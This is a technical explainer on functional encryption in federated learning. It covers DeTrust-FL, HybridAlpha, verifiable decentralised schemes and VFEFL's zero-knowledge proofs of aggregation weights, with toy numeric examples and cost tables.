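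Every client can now block the keys, but each must understand what it is approving. In *DeTrust-FL* (Xu, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2022), the clients agree on a participation matrix before training, in which each row lists the aggregation weights for one round. A client produces its key shares only after checking that its own weights are right, that every round includes enough clients, and that the server can't isolate one client by combining several rounds.

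This defends against an attack that needs no forbidden key. If clients 1, 2 and 3 take part in one round and only clients 1 and 2 in the next, the difference between the sums gives a rough estimate of client 3's contribution, as long as the other two contributions have changed little. Over many rounds, the server can build a system of equations and solve it.

DeTrust-FL is also meant to limit each key to a single round. But its key-generation algorithm, as described, takes no round number as input, and labelling only the ciphertexts doesn't stop someone from using one key on several rounds. Checking the whole matrix in advance may therefore matter more than the labels.

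Because every client has a veto, one missing key share can also block decryption, which is inconvenient when the clients are hospitals and almost unworkable when they are phones. Zhang, Han and Chen (2025) try to fix this with an adjustable threshold in *Flexible Threshold Multi-client Functional Encryption for Inner Product in Federated Learning*. In *Lightweight and Dynamic Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Functional Encryption*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) handle dropouts by dividing the clients into groups, and they tested their system on Raspberry Pi computers. Other designs split the server's job among several machines and require a set number of them to cooperate to decrypt.

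### What it costs

*Adaptive Federated Learning with Functional Encryption* (Sorbera, Zanetti and colleagues, 2025) compares schemes based on the DDH assumption with schemes based on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving equations that contain small random errors. A large quantum computer could break DDH, but no known quantum attack breaks LWE. The paper also compares selective security, which assumes that the attacker chooses its target messages before seeing the public key, with adaptive security, which drops this assumption. The table shows the time per round with 13 clients and a very small model of 4,641 parameters.

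| Scheme | Encryption | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| DDH, selective | 11.3 s | 48.3 s |
| DDH, adaptive | 14.8 s | 94.0 s |
| LWE, selective | 22.1 s | 2.5 s |
| LWE, adaptive | 32.2 s | 108.3 s |

The selective LWE scheme was by far the fastest at aggregation, partly because it has no discrete logarithm to solve. The adaptive version lost this advantage and needed 16.5 GiB of memory. If the times grew in proportion to model size, the selective DDH scheme would take almost three hours to aggregate a million parameters. All four schemes relied on a trusted authority.

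HybridAlpha reported much better figures. With ten clients and 118,110 parameters, encryption took about 4 seconds per client and decryption about 30 seconds. Two systems based on homomorphic encryption took about 35 seconds to encrypt, and 31 and 88 seconds to decrypt. HybridAlpha's decryption time rose to 60 seconds with 20 clients.

But Xu and colleagues gained part of HybridAlpha's speed by using one random number for a whole block of parameters instead of a new one for each. They also describe giving each client a key for only a single number. If the code followed that description, every parameter in a block had the same mask, and anyone with the ciphertexts could work out the differences between parameters, just as with 23 and 27 above. A safe version would probably be slower.

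More recent measurements favour homomorphic encryption. *Balancing Privacy–Quality–Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller, 2026) compares functional encryption with CKKS, a modern homomorphic scheme that packs many numbers into one ciphertext. The systems HybridAlpha was compared with used the older Paillier encryption. For a model with 83,126 parameters, the functional schemes had the following overheads relative to CKKS.

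| | Multi-input | Decentralised multi-client |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext size | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Encryption time | Over 700 times | Over 3,000 times |
| Aggregation and decryption time | Over 20 times | Over 20 times |

These figures are rough because Wang and colleagues ran each test once, with three simulated clients and open-source libraries, and estimated the values for this model size from tests at other sizes. Even so, the test conditions alone can't account for a gap of several hundred times.

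Functional encryption lets the server read the combined model without help, so the server can test the model's accuracy after each round. Wang and colleagues see this as a weakness, because the server can also try to reconstruct training data from the combined model.

### False data still decrypts

Most of these systems protect honest clients from a curious server but don't address poisoning. HybridAlpha explicitly excludes malicious updates, DeTrust-FL assumes that clients don't manipulate their updates, and Sorbera and colleagues treat poisoning as out of scope.

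A few newer systems are designed to screen clients' contributions. *BSR-FL* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) is meant to combine privacy with resistance to malicious clients. *SRFed* (2026) uses decentralised functional encryption and filters out suspicious models by projecting their layers and grouping the results.

In *SAMFL*, the server has two kinds of key for the same ciphertexts. One reveals the combined update, and the other reveals cosine similarities, which the server uses to judge the updates. The server therefore learns more than a weighted sum. If it could choose any comparison vector, it could pick one with a 1 in a single position and zeros elsewhere. It would then learn how large the parameter in that position is relative to the whole update, much as the weights (1, 0, 0) would single out one client.

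Without screening, functional encryption hides a false contribution just as secure aggregation does. In a decentralised scheme, a malicious client can also send a false key share. If client 2 in the toy example sends a share of 12 instead of 10, the key becomes 15 and the server gets 101 − 15 × 7 = −4. In the real scheme, the search for a small exponent would fail, and the server could not tell which client had caused the failure.

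## What does "verifiable" add to functional encryption?

Besides sending a false key share, a malicious client can sabotage decryption by sending a random group element as its ciphertext. In the simple scheme of Chotard and colleagues, every group element is a valid encryption of some number, so a random element almost certainly encrypts an enormous one. The weighted sum is then enormous too, so the server's search for a small exponent fails. Encrypting a moderately large false number is worse in one respect, because the search succeeds and gives a wrong answer.

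If the server excludes clients that fail a check, attackers may also try to make honest clients fail it. For example, if two of ten hospitals are malicious and can get two honest hospitals excluded, their share of the group rises from 20% to 25%.

Verifiable functional encryption adds checks on ciphertexts and keys that anyone can carry out (Suzuki, Emura and colleagues, 2020, *Verifiable Functional Encryption using Intel SGX*). The checks use no secret information, so other clients can repeat them and confirm that an excluded client broke the rules.

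### One message behind every result

Badrinarayanan, Goyal and colleagues, in *Verifiable Functional Encryption*, introduced the concept in 2016. They pointed out that the standard definition of functional encryption ignores the possibility that whoever encrypts the data, or whoever issues the keys, is malicious. Their own definition requires that if a ciphertext $C$ passes the public check, there is a message $x$ such that

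$$\mathrm{Dec}(k_f, C) = f(x) \quad \text{for every function } f \text{ and every key } k_f \text{ that passes its own check}$$

The message has to be the same for all keys. Suppose a message consists of two numbers, and keys for the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) return 2, 4 and 9. No message gives all three results, because 2 + 4 is 6. Either the ciphertext or one of the keys should therefore have failed its check.

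This definition requires the attacker's chance of success to be exactly zero, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and chooses the system's public parameters. Most practical zero-knowledge proofs can't meet this standard. If the challenge comes from a hash, for example, an attacker with unlimited computing power can try opening messages until one produces a challenge it has prepared for. Badrinarayanan and colleagues gave a general method for making functional encryption verifiable, but not an efficient scheme.

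The definition also does little to prevent poisoning, because it allows any message. A client that enters 1,100 instead of 100 has still encrypted a consistent message.

### Rules for inputs and protection from false blame

*Verifiable Decentralized Multi-Client Functional Encryption for Inner Product* (Nguyen, Phan and Pointcheval, 2023) addresses both problems. Its definition considers only attackers who have realistic computing power and can't choose the public parameters, and it allows them a negligible chance of success. It also adds predicates, rules that the inputs must satisfy, such as being a whole number from 0 to 15. A separate predicate covers the aggregation weights.

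Each client attaches a proof to its ciphertext and another to its key share. The public checks either accept all the clients' submissions or produce a list of clients to blame. To define security, Nguyen and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker takes over any clients it likes, sees ciphertexts and key shares from the honest ones, and submits its own. The attacker wins in either of two cases:

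- Every check passes, but no set of inputs that obeys the rules could have produced all the decrypted results.
- A check fails, and the list of clients to blame includes an honest one.

Suppose two clients may each enter a number from 0 to 15, and their aggregation weights are 1 and 2. The largest valid result is 15 + 2 × 15 = 45. The attacker has won if all the checks pass and the server decrypts 60.

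### Why ordinary masks are hard to prove

Because the clients hide their key shares from the server, each one has to prove that its hidden share is correct. The difficulty of this proof depends on how the clients hide the shares.

One efficient method uses masks like those in secure aggregation. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret $K_{ij}$, and a pseudorandom function $F$ combines it with the label $\ell$ to produce a new mask each time. To hide a number $x_i$, client $i$ sends

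$$c_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} F(K_{ij}, \ell) - \sum_{j<i} F(K_{ij}, \ell)$$

These masks take little computation to produce but much more to prove correct. The function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random, which leaves no simple algebraic relation for a proof like Schnorr's to use. The client would need a general-purpose proof covering every step of the function, and with 1,000 clients it would have to prove 999 masks correct. Nguyen and colleagues considered this impractical.

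### A sum that clients can prove

Their alternative replaces the pseudorandom function with plain multiplication in a group. Each client picks a secret $t_i$ and publishes $T_i = g^{t_i}$. To hide $x_i$, it sends

$$C_i = f^{x_i} \cdot \Big(\prod_{j>i} T_j \prod_{j<i} T_j^{-1}\Big)^{t_i}$$

where $f$ is another group element. With three clients, the masks are powers of $g$ with the following exponents.

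| Client | Exponent of $g$ in the mask |
|---|---|
| 1 | $t_1t_2 + t_1t_3$ |
| 2 | $t_2t_3 - t_1t_2$ |
| 3 | $-t_1t_3 - t_2t_3$ |

Each product appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the products cancel in the exponent when the server multiplies the three ciphertexts, leaving only $f^{x_1+x_2+x_3}$.

The server still has to recover the sum from the exponent. It can't find the sum by trying possible values, because the hidden numbers here are secret keys with dozens of digits. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a group in which discrete logarithms are hard in general but easy for powers of $f$.

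Ordinary multiplication shows how this can work if we keep only the last four digits of every result. The powers of 101 are then 0101, 0201, 0301 and so on, so the first two digits give the exponent. In the decentralised example of the previous section, two clients had the second-layer secrets 2 and 6, and the server had to learn their sum, 8, during setup. They can do this as follows:

1. Client 1 picks $t_1 = 2$ and publishes $7^2 = 49$. Client 2 picks $t_2 = 3$ and publishes $7^3 = 343$.
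2. Each raises the other's number to the power of its own secret. Both get $7^6$, which ends in 7649.
3. Client 1 multiplies $101^2$, or 0201, by 7649 and sends 7449.
4. Client 2 divides $101^6$, or 0601, by 7649. It sends 4249, because 4249 × 7649 ends in 0601.
5. The server multiplies 7449 by 4249. The result ends in 0801, so the sum is 8.

This toy version is not secure. The real scheme uses class groups from number theory, because nobody knows a practical way to count the elements in the part of the group that supplies the masks. An attacker who knew this number could raise a client's ciphertext to that power. This would turn the mask into 1, and the attacker could read the client's secret from the remaining power of $f$.

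Class groups also let the designers choose how many distinct powers $f$ has. Nguyen and colleagues set this number to the large prime used in the pairing group that handles the rest of the scheme, so exponents of $f$ and exponents in the pairing group are calculated modulo the same prime.

A client can use an extended version of Schnorr's proof to prove that $C_i$ is correct. The client shows that it knows an $x_i$ and a $t_i$ that fit both $C_i$ and the published $T_i$. Anyone can compute the product in the brackets from public values, so the proof stays the same size however many clients there are.

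### From one use to many

In this scheme, each client can safely mask only one number, because using the same mask on a second would reveal the difference between the two.

The clients therefore use the class-group sum only once, during setup, to give the server the sum of their second-layer secrets. After that, they hide their key shares with the labelled encryption of Chotard and colleagues, which is safe to use many times. The label identifies the set of aggregation weights, so the server can't combine shares that clients made for different sets of weights. This layer also uses only simple operations on exponents, so the clients can prove each step efficiently.

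### Tying keys and ciphertexts to one secret

During setup, each client also publishes a commitment to the secret it will use to encrypt its data. The client must later prove that every ciphertext and key share uses this same secret. In the real scheme, the secret is a pair of numbers and the commitment is two group elements. Only one pair of numbers can match a given commitment.

The basic technique runs Schnorr's proof on two values at once. Take the earlier toy group, the powers of 2 with remainders after division by 23. A client with the secret 6 has published $2^6 = 18$ and now sends $13^6 = 6$. To prove that both contain the same exponent, it picks the random number 4 and sends $2^4 = 16$ and $13^4 = 18$. The challenge is 2, and the client answers 5, as in the earlier example. The server then makes two checks:

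- $2^5$ and $16 \times 18^2$ both give 9.
- $13^5$ and $18 \times 6^2$ both give 4.

One answer has to satisfy both equations, so in a large group, a client that used two different exponents would almost certainly fail the check. The full proof for a key share links more values, because it must also show that the client used the same second-layer secret in the class group and the pairing group.

These proofs stop the sabotage from the end of the previous section, where client 2 sent a share of 12 instead of 10. Client 2's secret is 5 and its aggregation weight is 2, so only a share of 2 × 5 = 10 passes the check. If client 2 committed to 6 from the start, 12 would be the correct share, but it would also have to encrypt its data with 6, and its ciphertext would be 6 × 7 + 4 = 46 instead of 39. The server would then compute 23 + 2 × 46 = 115, subtract 15 × 7 = 105, and still get the right answer,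 10.

A correct key share can still help reveal a single client's data. The rule for aggregation weights only requires each weight to be within a set range, so it allows the weights (1, 0, 0), which reveal client 1's data. Clients still have to decide for themselves which weights to approve.

Nguyen and colleagues also considered how an attacker could get an honest client blamed. An honest client's class-group ciphertext depends on the values $T_j$ that the other clients publish. If one of these isn't a group element, the honest client's proof may fail. But anyone can check the published values first and see which client sent the bad one.

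### Keeping inputs within a range

A range proof shows that a hidden number lies between 0 and $2^m - 1$. A client can construct one by writing the number in binary, committing to each digit, and proving that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the hidden number. For $m = 8$, the range is 0 to 255. In binary, 100 is 01100100, which fits into eight digits, but 1,100 needs eleven, so a client can't produce a valid proof for it.

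Model parameters can be negative, so the clients could add a fixed amount, such as 128, to each parameter before encrypting it, and the server could correct for this after decryption.

Checking a ciphertext depends mainly on the range proof, because every group element encrypts some number and a check without a range would accept even a random element. The range also keeps the final sum small enough for the server to recover.

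The protection this gives depends on the number of clients. Nguyen and colleagues use the example of an energy supplier that wants to know its customers' total consumption without seeing when the people in each household get up or go out. Suppose 1,000 households may each report 0 to 15 units. If ten of them lie, they can change the average by at most 0.15 units, whereas two liars in a group of ten can change it by up to 3.

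Another drawback of a range rule in federated learning is that it treats each parameter separately. Nguyen and colleagues' scheme can support other rules, and Cai and colleagues build on it in VFEFL by adding a rule that compares a client's whole model with a baseline model.

### What the proofs cost

Nguyen and colleagues estimate the amount of computation by counting exponentiations, which raise a group element to a large power. They assume that clients use Bulletproofs, a type of range proof whose size grows only with the logarithm of $m$. Creating the proof for one ciphertext takes about $12m + 17$ exponentiations. The table gives the estimates for $m = 16$, which allows numbers from 0 to 65,535.

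| | One ciphertext | One key share |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the proof | 209 exponentiations | 16 exponentiations |
| Size of the proof | 15 group elements and 10 numbers | 8 group elements and 6 numbers |
| Checking the proof | One combined exponentiation with 59 terms | 24 exponentiations |

This overhead is modest for an energy supplier that needs one number from each household, but not for federated learning. A client needs only one key share for each set of aggregation weights, but it has to encrypt every parameter. For a model with a million parameters, the range proofs would require 209 million exponentiations per client in every round, which would take almost six hours at 10,000 exponentiations per second.

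The server can save time by checking many proofs together. For key shares, it combines the clients' commitments using the aggregation weights and compares the result with the finished key. In the toy example, commitments to 3 and 5 with weights 1 and 2 combine into a commitment to 13, which must match the key. The combined check takes two exponentiations per client plus six pairings, so a group of ten needs 20 exponentiations and six pairings instead of 240 exponentiations. The server needs to examine each share only if the combined check fails, to find which client caused the failure.

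Checking ciphertexts together saves less. For 1,024 clients and $m = 16$, the paper's formulas give about 19,500 terms in total, compared with about 60,400 for separate checks. The server would still have to repeat the check for every parameter.

Because each key share has its own proof, the scheme can identify any number of malicious clients without extra rounds of messages. ACORN, a related system for secure aggregation, needs several rounds to do this.

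### Fixed membership

Even after the server identifies a malicious client, it can't finish the round without that client. The server's key for the second layer is the sum of all the clients' second-layer secrets. If one client's key share is missing or false, the sum no longer matches the remaining shares, and the other clients have to repeat the setup. They also have to repeat it when an honest hospital loses its connection or a new one wants to join.

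Nguyen and colleagues left open whether a verifiable scheme could let clients join at any time. Schemes without public checks already allow this, and Nguyen's *Dynamic Decentralized Functional Encryptions from Pairings in the Standard Model* continues that line of work.

The privacy proof also covers only attackers who decide which clients to take over before the system starts, and it assumes that all honest clients send their ciphertexts for a given label. If some are missing, the server might learn more than it should. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding a layer of encryption that the server can remove only when it has every client's ciphertext.

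### Checking the server's result

Some papers use "verifiable" for a different check, in which the clients confirm that the server has combined their contributions correctly. The proofs in Nguyen and colleagues' scheme don't prevent a malicious server from reporting a weighted sum of 40 when the true sum is 10. The clients could detect the false result by collecting all the ciphertexts and key shares and repeating the decryption, but that would be a lot of work for each of them.

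*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* introduces a system called VTSAFL for this purpose. It divides the decryption key among several servers, and any $t$ of them can decrypt the sum together. Each server computes a partial decryption and attaches a proof that it did so correctly, of the same two-equation type as above. The clients discard any partial decryption with an invalid proof and combine the rest. The system is designed to withstand up to $t - 1$ malicious servers, even if they collude, but it relies on a trusted authority to create and distribute the keys.

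In tests on handwritten digits, VTSAFL reached the same accuracy as existing schemes while cutting total training time by more than 40% and communication by up to 50%. Part of the saving comes from keeping the decryption keys and the servers' partial results the same size regardless of the number of clients.

The paper describes VTSAFL as resistant to poisoning attacks, but this refers only to poisoning by the servers. If a client submits 1,100 instead of 100, the servers can combine the false number correctly and prove that they did, so their proof doesn't protect against false input from clients.

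| Attack | Nguyen and colleagues | VTSAFL |
|---|---|---|
| A client enters a number outside the allowed range | Detected | Not detected |
| A client sends a false key share | Detected | Doesn't arise, because the authority makes the keys |
| A server reports a false result | Not detected unless clients repeat the decryption | Detected |

*Malicious-Resistant Non-Interactive Verifiable Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check the server in cross-device systems, where clients can't wait for many rounds of messages. It uses garbling, which encrypts each step of a calculation so that the server can carry it out without revealing the values to it or letting it forge a different result. Zhu and colleagues tested the system on a single-board computer, a cheap device with limited processing power, and found that it remained efficient compared with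 earlier systems.

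## How does VFEFL check a client's model without seeing it?

VFEFL compares each client's whole model with a baseline model that the server trained on clean data. The client proves the result of this comparison without revealing its model.

Cai and Han described the first version of VFEFL in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning against Malicious Clients Based on Verifiable Functional Encryption* in June 2025. Weizhi Meng joined them for a revised version, published in a journal in 2026. VFEFL's encryption scheme, cross-ciphertext decentralised verifiable functional encryption (CC-DVFE), extends the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, in which each proof concerns a single encrypted number. In CC-DVFE, a client still encrypts every parameter separately, but one proof covers a relationship among all of them.

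VFEFL needs only one server and no trusted authority, whereas many earlier schemes that screen encrypted models rely on a trusted party or on two servers that don't collude. VFEFL does need a root dataset on the server. It also assumes that the server is honest-but-curious, that at least two clients are honest, and that every client completes each round.

### The aggregation rule

Let $W_0$ be the baseline model and $W_i$ the local model of client $i$. The client's aggregation weight is

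$$y_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{W_i \cdot W_0}{W_i \cdot W_i}\right)$$

The server adds up the weighted models and rescales the sum to the length of the baseline model, which gives the new global model $W$:

$$W^* = \sum_i y_i W_i \qquad\qquad W = \frac{\lVert W_0 \rVert}{\lVert W^* \rVert}\, W^*$$

The top of the fraction is positive if the client's model and the baseline point in broadly the same direction. The bottom is the squared length of the client's model, which cancels the effect of scaling the model up. Suppose the baseline is (4, 0) and four clients take part.

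| Client | Local model | $W_i \cdot W_0$ | $W_i \cdot W_i$ | Aggregation weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | 16 | 20 | 0.8 | (3.2, 1.6) |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 16 | 32 | 0.5 | (2, −2) |
| 3 | (400, −400) | 1,600 | 320,000 | 0.005 | (2, −2) |
| 4 | (−40, 10) | −160 | 1,700 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Clients 2 and 3 contribute the same amount, although client 3's model is a hundred times longer. Client 4's model points away from the baseline, so it contributes nothing.

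Each contribution is the projection of the baseline $W_0$ onto the direction of the client's model $W_i$. Its length is $\lVert W_0 \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models, so it cannot be longer than the baseline.

The four contributions add up to (7.2, −2.4), a vector of length 7.59. The server shrinks this to the baseline's length of 4 and gets (3.79, −1.26). A plain average would have given (92, −98).

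The rule limits the harm a client can do but doesn't remove it. Clients 2 and 3 still pull the second parameter below zero, although client 1's value for it was positive. Their updates point 45 degrees away from the baseline, the angle that pushes the model furthest sideways, meaning at right angles to the baseline. Before rescaling, no client can move the sum sideways by more than half the baseline's length, which is 2 in this example.

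Unlike FedAvg, the rule ignores how much data a client has. Two hospitals have equal influence if their models point in the same direction, even if one has a hundred times as many patient records.

### Why a ratio is easier to prove than a cosine

Cai and colleagues based their rule on FLTrust but replaced its cosine with a ratio that is easier to prove. The two rules are closer than they look. FLTrust multiplies each update $g_i$ by its trust score and rescales it to the length of the server's update $g_0$. If the score is positive, the result is

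$$\frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i \rVert\,\lVert g_0 \rVert} \cdot \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\; g_i \;=\; \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{g_i \cdot g_i}\; g_i$$

This is the same projection as in VFEFL. The lengths, which involve square roots, cancel or combine into $g_i \cdot g_i$.

VFEFL and FLTrust differ at the end. FLTrust divides the total by the sum of the trust scores, so its server needs the cosines. VFEFL's server sets the length of the sum after decryption, when it can read the numbers, so that step needs no proof.

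The other difference is that FLTrust compares updates, while VFEFL compares whole local models. All the local models in a round start from the same global model, so the angle between a harmful one and the others may still be small.

To check a claimed ratio $y$, the server has to establish that

$$y \times (W_i \cdot W_i) = W_i \cdot W_0$$

This equation contains only additions and multiplications, which proofs like Schnorr's can work with. A claimed cosine would also involve the length of the client's model, which for (4, 2) is the square root of 20, about 4.472. The client would have to round this number and prove that the rounding was correct. Squaring both sides would remove the root, but also the minus sign that distinguishes client 4 from the others.

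The cut-off at zero could have caused similar trouble, because comparisons are awkward to prove. VFEFL avoids this by having each client reveal its ratio before the cut-off, so that anyone can replace a negative ratio with zero.

### Eight algorithms

CC-DVFE consists of eight algorithms. The first two run once, and the other six run in every round.

| Algorithm | Who runs it | Result |
|---|---|---|
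| SetUp | Server | Public parameters |
| KeyGen | All clients | Secret keys, and public values for checking them |
| Encrypt | Each client | Encrypted model and ciphertext proof |
| VerifyCT | Server | Acceptance, or a list of clients whose ciphertexts failed |
| DKeyGenShare | Each client | Key share and proof |
| VerifyDK | Server | Acceptance, or a list of clients whose key shares failed |
| DKeyComb | Server | Decryption key for the weighted sum |
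| Decrypt | Server | Weighted sum of the models |

At the start of a round, the server trains the baseline model on the root dataset and sends it to the clients along with the current global model. Each client trains and encrypts its local model, makes its key share, and uploads both with the two proofs. The server checks the proofs, decrypts the weighted sum, rescales it and sends out the new global model.

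Clients in VFEFL need the baseline model to calculate their ratios, so a malicious client always knows which model the server will compare its own with. In FLTrust, by contrast, the server can keep its own update private.

An example with two clients and two parameters shows how the encryption works. As in the earlier toy scheme, ordinary arithmetic replaces the exponents, so this version isn't secure. The baseline is (4, 2). Client 1's local model is (2, 1), so its aggregation weight is 10/5 = 2. Client 2's local model is (3, −1), so its weight is 10/10 = 1. The server should get 2 × (2, 1) + 1 × (3, −1) = (7, 1).

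### Three secrets for each client

In SetUp, the server publishes the groups and hash functions that everyone will use. The hash functions map labels to group elements, so all the clients can compute the same elements without needing an authority to supply them.

In KeyGen, each client chooses three secrets and publishes a value that depends on each. In the real scheme, each secret is a pair of numbers, but the formulas here treat it as a single number for readability.

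| Secret | Purpose | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| $s_i$ | Encrypts the model | $\mathrm{com}_i = v^{s_i}$ |
| $k_i$ | Hides the key shares | $d_i = f^{k_i} \cdot M_i^{t_i}$ |
| $t_i$ | Hides $k_i$ during setup | $T_i = \hat{g}^{\,t_i}$ |

The first published value is the client's commitment to its encryption key. The other two are used to compute the class-group sum described in the previous section, which gives the server only the sum of the $k_i$. $M_i$ is the product of the other clients' published $T_j$, with the $T_j$ of lower-numbered clients inverted. A client can compute its $d_i$ only after every other client has published its $T_j$, so this step requires the clients to interact.

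In the example, the clients' encryption secrets are 3 and 5, and their second-layer secrets are 2 and 6. The server learns only that the second-layer secrets add up to 8.

### Encrypting the model

Client $i$ converts its parameters to whole numbers $x_{i,1}, x_{i,2}, \dots$ and encrypts each one as

$$C_{i,j} = u_j^{\,s_i} \cdot w_j^{\,x_{i,j}}$$

The element $u_j$ provides the mask and $w_j$ carries the parameter. Every client computes $u_j$ from the round's label and the parameter's position $j$, and $w_j$ from a separate label for that position. Because $w_j$ differs between positions, the server can't usefully combine client 1's first parameter with client 2's second. The result would contain powers of two unrelated elements, and the search for a small exponent would fail.

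In the example, let the masks use the numbers 7 for the first parameter and 9 for the second.

| Client | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 7 + 2 = 23 | 3 × 9 + 1 = 28 |
| 2 | 5 × 7 + 3 = 38 | 5 × 9 − 1 = 44 |

Cai and colleagues' journal manuscript uses one element $u$ for the whole model, although their full version gives each parameter its own. Sharing a mask would be unsafe here too, because the server could divide one ciphertext by another to cancel the mask, then try pairs of parameters until one fitted.

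### Proving the aggregation weight

Each client attaches a proof to its ciphertexts. Cai and colleagues could not simply reuse the inner-product proofs they considered, because those proofs are not zero-knowledge and don't fit the structure of these ciphertexts.

The server first multiplies all of a client's ciphertexts together. Leaving out the client's number $i$, this gives

$$V = \bar{u}^{\,s} \cdot \prod_j w_j^{\,x_j}$$

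where $\bar{u}$ is the product of all the $u_j$. If $x$ is the client's model and $x_0$ the baseline, both written as whole numbers, the client has to prove three things:

- It knows a secret $s$ and a model $x$ that fit $V$.
- The ratio $y$ that it has announced satisfies $y \times (x \cdot x) = x \cdot x_0$.
- Its commitment $v^s$ contains the same secret $s$.

The proof follows the same pattern as Schnorr's but applies it to the whole model at once.

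**Blinding the model.** The client picks a random list of numbers $b$, one for each parameter, and a random number $\rho$. It sends

$$B = \bar{u}^{\,\rho} \cdot \prod_j w_j^{\,b_j} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = v^{\rho}$$

The client will later reveal only the blinded vector $L = x + \alpha b$, where $\alpha$ is a challenge it doesn't know yet. Because $b$ is random, $L$ could equally have come from any model. The numbers in $L$ wrap around at the size of the group, a huge prime, so their size reveals nothing about the model either.

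**Committing to the inner products.** The server can calculate inner products of $L$ but needs to know about inner products of $x$. The two are related by simple polynomials in $\alpha$:

$$L \cdot L = \underbrace{x \cdot x}_{t_0} + \underbrace{2\,(b \cdot x)}_{t_1}\,\alpha + \underbrace{b \cdot b}_{t_2}\,\alpha^2$$

$$L \cdot x_0 = x \cdot x_0 + \underbrace{b \cdot x_0}_{t'}\,\alpha$$

If the announced ratio is correct, $x \cdot x_0$ equals $y\,t_0$, so the second line becomes $y\,t_0 + t'\alpha$. The client commits to the four numbers $t_0$, $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t'$. Its commitment to $t_0$ is $T_0 = g^{t_0}\,\bar{u}^{\,\tau_0}$, where $\tau_0$ is random, and it makes $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T'$ the same way.

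**The challenge.** As in other one-message proofs, the client derives $\alpha$ from a hash of its opening message.

The client replies with $L$, $t = L \cdot L$ and $\omega = s + \alpha\rho$. It also sends $\tau$ and $\tau'$, which combine the random numbers from its commitments in the same proportions as the two polynomials.

**The five checks.** The server accepts the proof only if all of these hold.

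| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| $t = L \cdot L$ | The client calculated $t$ correctly |
| $g^{t}\,\bar{u}^{\,\tau} = T_0 \cdot T_1^{\,\alpha} \cdot T_2^{\,\alpha^2}$ | $T_0$ contains $x \cdot x$ |
| $g^{L \cdot x_0}\,\bar{u}^{\,\tau'} = T_0^{\,y} \cdot (T')^{\alpha}$ | The ratio $y$ is correct |
| $\bar{u}^{\,\omega} \prod_j w_j^{\,L_j} = V \cdot B^{\alpha}$ | $L$ is a blinded version of the model in $V$ |
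| $v^{\omega} = \mathrm{com} \cdot R^{\alpha}$ | The client used the secret it committed to |

The ratio is convenient in the third check because $T_0$ hides $x \cdot x$, and the server only has to raise $T_0$ to the power $y$ to multiply this hidden number by $y$.

In the example, client 1 has $x = (2, 1)$ and announces $y = 2$. Suppose it picks $b = (1, 3)$. Then $t_0 = 5$, $t_1 = 10$, $t_2 = 10$ and $t' = 10$. If the challenge is 2, the blinded vector is (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 3) = (4, 7). The second and third checks then come down to two sums:

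- $L \cdot L$ is 16 + 49 = 65, and the polynomial gives 5 + 2 × 10 + 4 × 10 = 65.
- $L \cdot x_0$ is 16 + 14 = 30, and the polynomial gives 2 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 30.

Suppose client 1 wants twice the influence and announces a ratio of 4. If it guesses that the challenge will be 2, it can commit to $t' = 5$ instead of 10, and the second sum still works, because 4 × 5 + 2 × 5 = 30. But if the challenge is 3, the blinded vector is (5, 10) and $L \cdot x_0$ is 40, while the polynomial gives only 4 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 35. In a large group, the client has a negligible chance of guessing the challenge.

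The proof is about as long as the model, because $L$ contains one number for every parameter. With 256-bit numbers, $L$ alone would be 32 megabytes for a model with a million parameters. Creating the proof takes roughly one exponentiation per parameter, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' scheme needs 209 for a range of 0 to 65,535.

VFEFL achieves part of this saving by checking less. Its proof doesn't limit the size of any individual parameter, and it constrains only the product of the ciphertexts, not each ciphertext separately.

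The equation for the ratio is also exact. The example was chosen to give whole-number aggregation weights, 2 and 1, but real weights are usually fractions such as 0.8. Decryption works only if the weighted sum is a fairly small whole number, so the weights need rounding. A rounded weight generally won't satisfy the equation, and the proof doesn't allow for rounding error.

### Making and combining the key shares

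The client next replaces its ratio with zero if it is negative. To authorise the server to use the resulting weight $y_i$, it makes the key share

$$D_i = q^{\,k_i} \cdot h^{\,s_i y_i}$$

Here $h$ is a public element and $q$ is the hash of a label for the key. The second factor is the share, and the first factor hides it. In the example, the two shares are 3 × 2 = 6 and 5 × 1 = 5. If $q$ corresponds to the number 4, client 1 sends 2 × 4 + 6 = 14 and client 2 sends 6 × 4 + 5 = 29.

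A second zero-knowledge proof shows that the share is correct. The client proves that it knows three secrets that satisfy four equations:

$$T_i = \hat{g}^{\,t_i} \qquad d_i = f^{k_i} M_i^{\,t_i} \qquad D_i = q^{k_i} h^{s_i y_i} \qquad \mathrm{com}_i = v^{s_i}$$

Each secret appears in two neighbouring equations, so the four equations form a chain from the mask in the setup to the commitment to the encryption key. As in the earlier two-equation proof, the client sends one answer per secret, which must work in both equations. A client that used a different $k_i$ in its key share than during setup would therefore fail the check on either the second or the third equation.

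The answer for $t_i$ can't wrap around at a known number as the others do, because nobody knows how many elements the relevant part of the class group has. The client instead draws the random number for $t_i$ from a range so much larger than the secret that adding the two reveals practically nothing about $t_i$.

The server multiplies all the key shares together and removes the masks, using the sum $d$ of the second-layer secrets:

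$$\frac{\prod_i D_i}{q^{\,d}} = h^{\sum_i s_i y_i}$$

In the example, 14 + 29 = 43, and subtracting 8 × 4 = 32 leaves a key of 11. This equals 2 × 3 + 1 × 5, the weighted sum of the encryption secrets.

Even a client with a weight of zero has to send a key share. Its share contains only the mask $q^{k_i}$, but $d$ includes its $k_i$, so the masks would not cancel without that share.

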